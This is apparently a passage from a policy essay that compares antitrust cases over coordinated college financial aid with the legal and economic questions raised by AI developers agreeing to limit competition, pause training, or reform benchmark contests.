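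The practice spread well beyond the Ivy League. NBER's *College Financial Aid and Antitrust Action* puts 23 colleges in the group that the government investigated, about half of the most selective private colleges in the country. MIT counted more than 50 that took part at some point before the meetings ended, according to MIT News' *Vest Hopes for Fresh Look at Antitrust Aid Case*.

MIT argued that Overlap prevented bidding wars for sought-after students and so left more money for those in need, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Watching the Overlap Case* (1993). If two colleges each offered $20,000 in merit aid to the same ten strong applicants from rich families, the applicants would choose as they would have without the aid, say five to each college. The colleges would together spend $200,000 without either gaining a student, though each of the ten families would be $20,000 better off.

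The spending therefore gives no college an advantage over the others, but it benefits the students who receive it. If the colleges stopped bidding and spent the $200,000 on poorer students, most people would probably call the result fairer, but the ten families would lose their aid. The colleges could also keep the money, since a ban on merit aid would not require them to spend it on anyone.

The group's formula gives some reason for suspicion, because every departure from the federal formula made aid less generous. When a student's parents were divorced, for example, the federal formula expected money only from the parent the student lived with, while Overlap expected it from both. Smaller awards could stretch a fixed budget over more students, or they could save colleges money. Families had few comparable colleges to turn to for a better offer. In 1988, 82% of the students MIT admitted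 went to MIT, an Ivy League university or Stanford, and Stanford was the only one of these schools outside the group.

### United States v. Brown University

The Justice Department sued the nine universities on May 22, 1991. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* accuses them of conspiring since at least 1980 to restrain price competition for students who received aid. The eight Ivy League universities soon signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, and promised not to collaborate on aid, but MIT refused to sign. MIT News reports that the decree also stopped the eight from discussing future tuition or faculty pay, which the complaint hadn't mentioned. Many of the eight said they thought the meetings were lawful but wanted to avoid an expensive legal fight.

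Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In September 1992 a district judge applied a shortened version of that analysis, declined to consider the social benefits that MIT described, and ruled against MIT.

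The Third Circuit reversed the trial judge's decision on September 17, 1993, without holding that Overlap was legal. It agreed with him that financial aid is commerce, because aid is part of setting the price of college, but held that he had to carry out the full analysis. That meant weighing MIT's claims that Overlap improved education and gave needy students a wider choice of colleges. He could also consider that MIT was a nonprofit pursuing goals that Congress had endorsed. If he found MIT's case persuasive, the government would have to show that a less restrictive arrangement could achieve the same ends.

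Judge Joseph Weis, the third member of the panel in *United States v. Brown University*, would have ended the case there because he considered the aid charity, to which the Sherman Act didn't apply. MIT had more than three times as many applicants as it could accept and could have filled its classes with students who paid in full, so it had no commercial need to offer discounts. That is a good answer to the charge that MIT wanted revenue, but a weaker one if colleges compete for prestige, because aid attracts the strong students who add to a college's prestige. Weis dismissed this possibility as speculative, but later research on the U.S. News rankings makes it more believable.

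The Justice Department settled with MIT in December 1993, so no judge carried out the full analysis. The settlement let colleges that admitted students without considering their finances agree on general principles for aid, but not on what to offer an individual student.

### The exemption and its expiry

Congress passed a temporary exemption from antitrust law in 1992 and a longer-lasting one in Section 568 of the Improving America's Schools Act of 1994. Section 568 let colleges agree to give aid only for need and to use common principles for measuring it, provided that their aid officers stayed free to judge each case. The exemption applied only if the colleges admitted all their students "on a need-blind basis", without regard to family finances.

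In 1998 a group of universities formed the 568 Presidents Group, named after the section, and later adopted a shared formula called the Consensus Approach. Congress renewed the exemption several times, most recently in 2015, when it set an expiry date of September 30, 2022, according to the private college association NAICU. Congress then let the exemption lapse, and the group dissolved that November.

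Former students had already sued its members in January 2022, in a case that eventually named 17 universities. They argued that many of the universities had favored the children of donors and alumni, which broke the need-blind condition and so, in the words of Fortune (2024), "tainted the entire organization". Without the exemption, the shared formula would be open to the same challenge as Overlap.

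Ten universities settled for a total of $284 million, in amounts ranging from $13.5 million for the University of Chicago to $55 million for Vanderbilt, according to the plaintiffs' *Press Release Final Approval of 568 Case Settlement* (2024). Two later settlements brought the total to nearly $320 million. Cornell, Georgetown, MIT, Notre Dame and the University of Pennsylvania are still contesting the case.

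In January 2026 Judge Matthew Kennelly refused to decide the case without a trial. LCW's *Court Allows Claims Challenging Universities' Coordinated Financial Aid Methodology to Move Forward* (2026) explains that a jury could infer an agreement from evidence that the universities had written common principles, expected members to follow them and monitored whether they did. By June he had also let the students sue as a class. Their economist estimates the damages at $685 million, according to Berger Montague's *Federal Court Certifies Class of Tens of Thousands of Alumni* (2026), a release from one of the students' law firms. Antitrust law triples damages, so the five universities could owe about $1.7 billion after the earlier settlements are subtracted.

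PYMNTS's *Cornell, MIT Win Appeal Bid in $1.7 Billion Financial Aid Case* (2026) gives the same figure and reports that the potential damages were only about $100,000 before the class was certified. In August an appeals court agreed to review the certification. Law360's *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds* reports that the trial, which was due to start on November 4, has been delayed during the review.

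### Rules against poaching students

Colleges have also restrained competition through the ethics code of the National Association for College Admission Counseling, whose members include most well-known American colleges. Under the code, colleges could not offer special incentives, such as better housing, to students who applied through early decision. They also could not keep recruiting students who had committed to another college by May 1, or solicit transfers from students who had enrolled elsewhere.

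The Justice Department opened an investigation of early admissions in 2018. The association dropped the rules in September 2019, and when the department sued that December, the association settled the same day. Its members had defended the rules as protection for teenagers against high-pressure selling, and the rules did partly serve that purpose. But under them, a student who had already chosen a college could no longer expect a better offer from a rival. Once the rules were gone, colleges were free to compete for such students.

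In August 2026 a Massachusetts judge let an antitrust suit against 32 universities go ahead, according to Law360's *Mass. Judge Lets Early-Decision Antitrust Suit Proceed*. The students allege that the universities used early decision to raise tuition.

### What the agreements did to aid and access

Researchers disagree about whether students paid more. *Antitrust and Higher Education*, an economic study of Overlap, found that the agreement had no effect on the average tuition students paid. Dennis Carlton, one of the study's researchers, had been MIT's expert witness. Both sides might also expect an unchanged average if Overlap moved money from some students to others, so the average can't show who gained.

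The Government Accountability Office, which audits programs for Congress, studied the later exemption in *Higher Education* (2006). It found no significant effect on what students paid or whether they enrolled. Colleges that used the common formula had probably moved money from academic and athletic scholarships to grants for students in need, as they had promised. But low-income and minority students were no more likely to enroll at these colleges than at others. The lawsuit covers most of the universities from fall 2003, so the auditors could have seen only the first few years of that period.

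The students' economist, Hal Singer, reached a different result. He compared prices at each university when it belonged to the 568 Group with prices when it didn't, using about 700,000 observations. Singer first estimated an overcharge of $1,485 per student per year, according to Kennelly's opinion, reproduced in Burns Bair's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025). He lowered the estimate to $1,202 after adopting some of the universities' corrections to the data. The universities call the analysis junk science and object to how he measured price and which data he left out. Kennelly ruled on Singer's method, allowing a jury to hear his evidence, but did not decide whether the estimate is correct.

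MIT pointed out that the minority share of its students rose from 3% or 4% of undergraduates to 44% of the entering class in thirty years. But those years also brought the civil rights laws and a far more diverse population, so we can't credit Overlap with most of the increase.

The evidence that the agreements widened access is therefore weak. They probably did make aid depend more on need, but neither Congress's auditors nor the studies of price found the intended increase in poor students.

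### Agreements that AI developers might make

Bidding wars for researchers and races to release models look a lot like the contest that the Overlap Group tried to stop. Whether the law would let AI developers agree to compete less depends on what the agreement covers.

| Agreement between AI developers | Likely treatment under American antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Charging the same prices | Illegal per se |
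| Not recruiting one another's staff | Illegal per se, unless a legitimate joint project needs it |
| Limiting training or delaying releases | High risk, possibly illegal per se |
| Using the same test rules | Rule of reason, with low risk if anyone can take part |
| Reporting incidents to one another | Low risk if reports leave out prices and launch plans |
| Meeting a common safety standard | Rule of reason, with more risk if it keeps rivals' products off the market |

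The Justice Department has already enforced the second rule against Google, now a leading AI developer. In 2010 it sued Google, Apple and four other companies for agreeing not to approach one another's employees. The companies settled the same day.

Changing a test's rules is the legally safest way to reduce competition for rank. Arena could set its own limit on how many private variants each developer tests, so the developers wouldn't need to agree on anything. But if developers jointly refused to buy Arena's evaluations until it adopted the limit, a court might call that an illegal boycott. Each developer would have to decide independently whether to stop buying. The law schools that left the U.S. News rankings say they made their decisions independently.

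### Agreeing to pause

A joint pause in training would address the race more directly, but it carries the greatest legal risk of any safety measure. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement among competitors to limit output, which is normally illegal per se.

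He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves.

If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused in 2026, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. A contract between developers carries the most risk. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with an auditor who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a contract between developers, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

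To make a pause work, developers need clear commitments, notice of one another's results and a way to catch cheating, but these would also prove that they had an agreement. Kennelly relied on similar evidence of common principles and monitoring when he sent the universities towards trial.

MIT's partial victory offers AI developers limited help. The Third Circuit was lenient partly because MIT was a nonprofit with goals that Congress shared, while the leading AI developers sell products for profit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. In a 2021 case about college athletes, it said organizations that want an exemption for socially valuable aims should ask Congress. Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers.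 But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

Lawyers' caution also seems to affect cooperation that carries much less legal risk than a pause. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a main reason for not cooperating more. This explanation suits the companies, since blaming the law is more comfortable than admitting they would rather not share. Still, the International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully share even about outsiders' attempts to copy their models.

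### Proposals for an exemption

Developers have had less official guidance since late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked them to include a "safe harbor", a description of AI safety work they would promise not to challenge. New guidelines would help, but they wouldn't bind courts or stop private lawsuits like the one against the universities. The government's attitude is also mixed. In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said he wanted America to be an AI giant without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

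Congress could give firmer protection. In an article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill published in July, and an amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June take a similar approach. Both would protect companies that share information or assistance for AI security, but a company that is sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for that purpose. Neither would allow price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanging information about prices and costs.

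These proposals would make incident reports safer to share. They wouldn't clearly protect a joint pause, because an agreement to delay a product goes far beyond sharing information or assistance.

Felstead prefers to bring about a pause through a law that requires developers to stop when a model reaches a set danger level. Companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. He thinks such a law is unlikely soon. A milder option is for the government to supervise a voluntary agreement, as it did in 2020, when the Defense Production Act allowed companies to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

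The effect of an antitrust exemption depends heavily on its conditions, as the college exemption shows. Section 568 protected universities only if they admitted students need-blind, but nobody routinely checked whether they did, and the question took more than twenty years to reach a court. The students suing the universities also argue that favoritism by a few members removed the protection from all of them. An AI exemption written the same way would give developers a strong reason to monitor their partners' safety work. It could also deter careful developers from joining agreements with careless ones, whose behavior most needs to change.

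### Safety rules and cheaper rivals

Leading developers could use a safety agreement to protect themselves from competition. Suppose a common standard requires $20 million of testing for each model. A developer with $10 billion in annual sales would spend 0.2% of that on testing one model, while a startup with $40 million in sales would spend half. A rule requiring developers to monitor how people use their models would be even harsher, because developers of open-weight models, often the cheapest rivals, couldn't comply.

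A dominant company has used a safety standard against a competitor before. In the 1970s a company called Hydrolevel sold a new device that shut off boilers when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer helped run the committee that interpreted an engineering society's boiler safety code. The committee produced a letter implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and the manufacturer's salespeople showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable.

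ProMarket describes a similar danger in Project Glasswing, a security program in which 40 large firms share technical data and have access to an advanced AI model that their rivals can't use. Members can fix flaws in their products first, which ProMarket says could count as an illegal refusal to deal with outsiders. But releasing the model to everyone on the same day might be worse, because attackers would also get a model that is good at finding security flaws.

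Felstead accepts the general worry. He wants a narrow mechanism, with conditions that stop it from covering ordinary collusion, rather than a general exemption for AI companies. The boycott bans in the two congressional proposals serve that purpose, and they would still let a small developer sue if its larger rivals shut it out.

A rule can raise small developers' costs without being a pretext. An open-weight model that can help build weapons may be more dangerous than a closed one, because its developer can't withdraw it. A better test is whether the rule depends on what a model can do, and whether a cheaper rival can satisfy it in its own way. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking material from its training data instead of monitoring users. That approach could meet a standard that limits dangerous abilities, but not one that requires monitoring. Independent evaluators could also run the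 tests at a price small developers can afford, so that the largest companies don't decide who has met the standard or write it alone.

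## Comparing the cases: which spending cancels out and which agreements could hold

How American law treats an agreement to compete less depends on what the competitors agree to cut, and so do the agreement's economic effects. To see which cuts would be worth making, suppose all the leading AI developers reduced one kind of spending by the same proportion. If their ranking stayed the same and nobody outside the contest lost anything, that spending was canceling out.

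No developer publishes its spending in these categories, so the verdicts below are judgments based on how each kind of spending works.

| Spending | What remains if all rivals cut it equally | Does it cancel out? |
|---|---|---|
| Private variants | Nearly the same order, with less luck in the top scores; developers learn a little less about what users prefer | Mostly, after the first few variants |
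| Benchmark-specific tuning | The same models, with scores closer to their real ability | Yes |
| Record attempts with very large computing power per answer | The same models, with lower top scores; researchers find out later what extra computing power can do | Mostly, once someone has shown it can be done |
| Rushing releases | The same order, with each model arriving some weeks later and more time for testing | Partly |
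| Pay for star researchers | Mostly the same people doing the same work for less money | For developers, yes, but the researchers gain |
| Training computing power | The same order, with weaker models for everyone | No |
| General research | Fewer discoveries, including ones that outsiders would have used | No |

The most clearly wasteful spending seems to be small. Arena's sales to all its customers were running at $100 million a year in June 2026. Anthropic alone had $8.945 billion of computing and infrastructure expense in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is about $18 billion a year, nearly 180 times Arena's sales. Tuning may be an expensive exception, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of their ordinary training budgets goes to it.

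### What a record costs

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first version, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024 the foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model. With 6 attempts per task, o3 scored 75.7% at a cost of about $26 a task, and with 1,024 it scored 87.5% at about $4,560. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes that a person would do the same work for about $5 a task.

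The larger o3 run cost $456,000 for 100 tasks, and the smaller one $2,680. The larger run solved about 12 more tasks, so each extra one cost roughly $38,000. The public leaderboard had a $10,000 limit, so the smaller run took first place and the larger one didn't count. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 differed from the version ARC Prize had tested.

The expensive run showed researchers that more computing power kept improving the answers to unfamiliar puzzles. They would have learned much less from a rival repeating it. The price also collapsed within a year. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the same benchmark in December 2025 at roughly 1/390 of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. That works out at about $12 a task.

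Costs for 2026 are hard to compare with these because the test changed. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts a model into a simple game without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of whole runs, including these four.

| Test software | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
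| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Adapter | Medium | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| Adapter | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |

In this table the better scores also cost less, because Astra needed fewer moves to finish a game when it reasoned more. But the test software, or harness, mattered most. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which described the effect on an earlier model. Both settings are part of the service OpenAI sells to programmers, so the higher score may better reflect what customers get.

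The choice of harness can also decide who leads. In results ARC Prize published on December 4, 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using an adapter. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored 70.3% on the standard harness, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. Developers therefore have a reason to spend effort arguing about test conditions. The figures can also change. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after GPT-6 Astra's launch.

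A big budget no longer guarantees a high score on these games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results on a public set of them. One team scored 38.1% in May 2026 with a run that cost $18,000, and another scored 99.0% in July with a run that cost $400.

### Release dates

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four weeks after GPT-5.1, during its code red. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.1 and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Users got a much better model early, whatever the reason for the timing.

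Suppose every developer had to wait six weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The order would stay the same, and users would wait six weeks longer for the next improvement. If research continued during the wait, new models would keep arriving at the old pace, each six weeks behind the original schedule. Users would face the extra wait mainly once, at the start, while every later model would get six more weeks of testing. Slowing the research itself would be worse for users, because the gap would keep growing.

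### Researcher pay since Meta's 2025 offers

In July 2025 Meta was reportedly offering leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million to join its new superintelligence lab. Sam Altman said publicly that Meta was making offers, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed them but called the sums cheap compared with the value the companies create. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus. *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, recounts the dispute and argues that employers bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person.

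That would push pay above what a researcher adds. Say a researcher is worth $30 million to whichever of two developers hires them, and costs the other $20 million in lost sales. Each developer would pay up to $50 million, which is $30 million for what the researcher adds and $20 million to avoid the sales it would lose if its rival hired them.

Like merit aid at colleges, high pay mostly moves money, in this case from investors to researchers, so it still isn't waste in the way that tuning is. The turnover it causes comes closer to canceling out. The Huxiu article cites People in AI figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. But Meta may have ended up with stronger staff, and by November 2026 it had a model in fourth place on Arena. Researchers who move also help methods spread by taking their knowledge with them.

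The same article gives a median tenure of 0.8 years for Anthropic's researchers, but this may be due to hiring rather than even faster turnover. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%. If that growth took a year, at least 60% of the researchers were new, so the median would have been below one year even if nobody had left.

Pay has kept rising since Meta's offers. In 2025, OpenAI's British company gave its 110 staff £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares. That is an average of £2.3 million each, up from £1.1 million the year before, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, which summarizes a report in *The Guardian*. These figures are an imperfect guide to the contest for researchers because the London office also has sales, marketing and policy teams, though IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026) notes that researchers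 receive the highest pay. Part of the increase may also reflect OpenAI's rising value, since two-thirds of the total was in shares. Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month.

Developers can't lawfully agree to hold pay down or to stop recruiting from one another. The public would gain little if they could, since the savings would go to the companies.

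### Computing power

Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the two totals presumably count different things. Neither total separates spending on training from spending on answering customers' questions.

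The best public estimate of that split is for 2024. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power that year, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments, and much less went to the final training runs of released models. The share spent on serving customers has probably grown since then, because sales have grown. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 was 55% of its $16.286 billion in revenue, so customers were paying enough to cover it. This fits commercial competition much better than competition for rank.

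A cut in training would be hard to see on a leaderboard. Scores on many tests rise by a roughly constant amount each time computing power doubles, at least over a certain range. If a doubling adds 5 points, then

score = constant + 5 · log₂(computing power)

Suppose developer A trains with 400 units of computing power and developer B with 200, so A leads by 5 points. If both halve their computing power, each loses 5 points. A still leads by 5, but every user has a worse model.

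Both developers also have to cut by the same proportion. If A and B each gave up 100 units instead, A would have 300 and B 100, and A's lead would grow to about 8 points. A smaller developer would have good reason to reject that agreement.

Waste is therefore a poor argument for limiting training. The better argument is danger, which a leaderboard doesn't measure.

### The case for the contest

Competition on shared benchmarks helped to build modern AI. In the 1960s Bell Labs shared handwriting data that let laboratories check one another's results. Orr and Kang explain that one researcher trained his program on 40 people's handwriting and tested it on the other ten's, probably the first recorded case of the now universal practice of testing a program on data kept out of its training. In the 1980s the US government backed common standards for sharing data and evaluations. Under this approach,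 known as the Common Task Framework, everyone works on the same data towards the same goal, and a neutral referee scores the results. The statistician David Donoho credits the framework with much of machine learning's success in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017).

Moritz Hardt, who helped develop the game-theory model of tuning, defends benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* by arguing that rankings can be reliable even when scores aren't. His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs. When Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. This defense is weaker where scores are very close. When researchers added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, all of the top 30 coding agents changed rank.

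A contest can also require its winners to share what they learn. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition and that the best team solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.20 a task. In 2026 the two competitions drew 8,466 teams, and the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 91.25%. All the winning solutions are open source. One prize-winning paper describes a method that lets a model search a full record of its own moves, and any developer can now copy that method.

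The 2026 prizes came to nearly $1 million, or about $118 per team, which can't have paid for most teams' time. In Tullock's terms, the contestants probably spent more than the prizes were worth. But their spending didn't cancel out, because outsiders got the teams' methods.

Ordinary company research also affects other companies. It helps those that work on similar technology, which can build on its ideas, and hurts those that sell similar products, which lose customers. The harm to competitors is a positional externality. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen measured both effects among American companies from 1981 to 2001 in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). They found that the help outweighed the harm, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the company that paid for the research.

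If the same is true of AI, developers would do too little research without some extra reward, and rank could provide it. A project might cost $100 million and bring its developer $80 million in new sales, while other people gained $60 million from the ideas. The developer would turn it down, even though the project would leave society $40 million better off. If the project also brought a higher rank worth another $30 million, the developer would go ahead. But for the same $30 million, a developer would also spend $20 million on tuning that helps nobody.

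The estimate from other industries applies only partly to AI. AI methods probably spread faster than most, through open-weight models and researchers who change jobs, although the leading developers now publish less. These developers also work on very similar technology and sell very similar products, so both the help and the harm should be larger than average. The study measured value to companies, which leaves out accidents and misuse. When a method for making models more capable spreads quickly, dangerous abilities can spread with it.

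An average for all research can justify spending on the general research in the table and probably on much of the training, but not on the hundredth private variant.

### How colleges differ from AI developers

Colleges have the longest record of trying to compete less, but they differ from AI developers in four ways that affect whether an agreement would work.

| | American colleges | AI developers | Consequence for an agreement |
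|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Strong students, with a nearly fixed number of elite places | Customers in a growing market for improving products | Holding back takes more away from AI users |
| Rankings | One dominates | Many, with different leaders | No single publisher can change the incentives |
| Data | Largely public, partly because accreditors and the government require it | Anyone can test released models, but safety work and unreleased models are private | Members can't easily check on one another |
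| Rivals | Mostly in the same country | In several countries | A national agreement leaves some rivals out |

The first difference changes how an agreement would affect the public. When the Overlap colleges stopped bidding for the same students, the number of places stayed the same and the argument was over who got the money. If AI developers agreed to train less, everyone who uses AI would have weaker models.

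Foreign rivals wouldn't necessarily ruin an agreement among American developers, though they are the usual objection to one. In the Tullock contest with five developers and a prize of 100, each spends 16. If four agree to spend only 8 and the fifth, a foreign developer, refuses, its best reply is to raise its spending to 24.6.

| | Each of the four members | The outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit with no agreement | 4 | 4 |
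| Expected profit with the agreement | 6.1 | 18.9 |
| Chance of winning with no agreement | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of winning with the agreement | 14% | 43% |

The outsider gains most, but the members gain too, because total spending falls from 80 to about 57. If the only aim is to save money, four developers could sensibly go ahead without the fifth. The agreement makes less sense if the winner gets lasting power over the others or is careless about safety, because it more than doubles the outsider's chance of winning. An outsider that was short of chips couldn't respond so strongly.

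The members would still have to watch one another. If one secretly switched to its most profitable level of spending while the others kept to 8, its expected profit would rise from 6.1 to 9.2.

### Which remedies carry over

Changing the measure is the approach that carries over best to AI. When U.S. News stopped counting spending per student, law schools lost a reason to raise it, without having to agree among themselves. AI evaluators have made a similar change by publishing cost beside score. ARC Prize began to require cost figures after the o3 runs. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, level with GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. If every developer competes to be cheaper, their ranking may stay the same, but customers save money.

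Developers can game cost too, since it depends on the prices they set. A developer could discount a model at launch, both to make it look efficient and to attract customers, and raise the price later. Because AI has so many rankings, a change to one of them will redirect less spending than a change by U.S. News did.

Reporting ties would reduce the reward for tiny leads, but fixed tiers could increase it at the boundaries. Liberal arts colleges gained many more applications by reaching the front page of the U.S. News list than by moving up within it. A tier boundary on an AI leaderboard would have the same effect. Suppose each place is worth 5 more than the one below it, and overtaking a model one point ahead takes tuning effort worth 11. No developer would tune just to gain that place. If the leaderboard instead grouped models into tiers of five and shared the same rewards equally within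 each tier, crossing a boundary would be worth 25, so a developer just below one would have a strong reason to tune.

Arena's rank spread avoids this problem because each model has its own range, so there is no shared cutoff to cross. But Arena also gives every model a unique rank, and developers will advertise that rank as long as Arena publishes it.

Limits on submissions have no close equivalent among colleges, which report one set of figures a year. Evaluators can impose such limits without anyone's agreement, but only on their own lists. ARC Prize's $10,000 limit kept the expensive o3 run out of first place, yet the foundation presented the result at an OpenAI event with Altman. A note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still restricts the list to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but a chart of the leaderboard in the foundation's post on GPT-6 Astra includes runs that cost about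 twice that or more. A limit on private variants would be easier to enforce, because only Arena can collect its visitors' votes.

Audits with penalties worked against Columbia and Temple because both had reported false figures. In AI, they would suit cases like a developer entering one model and releasing another under the same name. They wouldn't stop tuning, since a tuned model gets the score its developer reports. The penalties would also have to be large. If a false first place is worth $40 million and auditors catch one case in five, the penalty must exceed $200 million before cheating stops paying on average. Removal from a leaderboard probably costs a developer much less. Courts could impose larger penalties, especially on companies with publicly traded shares, whose investors can sue over misleading claims.

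Agreements backed by law are the hardest to carry over to AI, but developers are unlikely to accept long pauses without legal backing. The Overlap Group kept its agreement for decades partly because officials met every April and saw one another's offers. AI developers would need something similar, such as outside evaluators with access to every member's unreleased models. They would also need legal protection for using such an arrangement.

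A minimum period of outside testing before release is the agreement most likely to hold. Evaluators could confirm the dates, users would lose little, and a government could require the same of any foreign developer that wanted to sell in its market. A limit on training would require inspectors in data centers, hold back useful models, and give a foreign developer that stayed out a better chance of taking the lead. A government would have to believe that the danger was serious enough to justify these drawbacks, and it would probably need at least one other government to agree.
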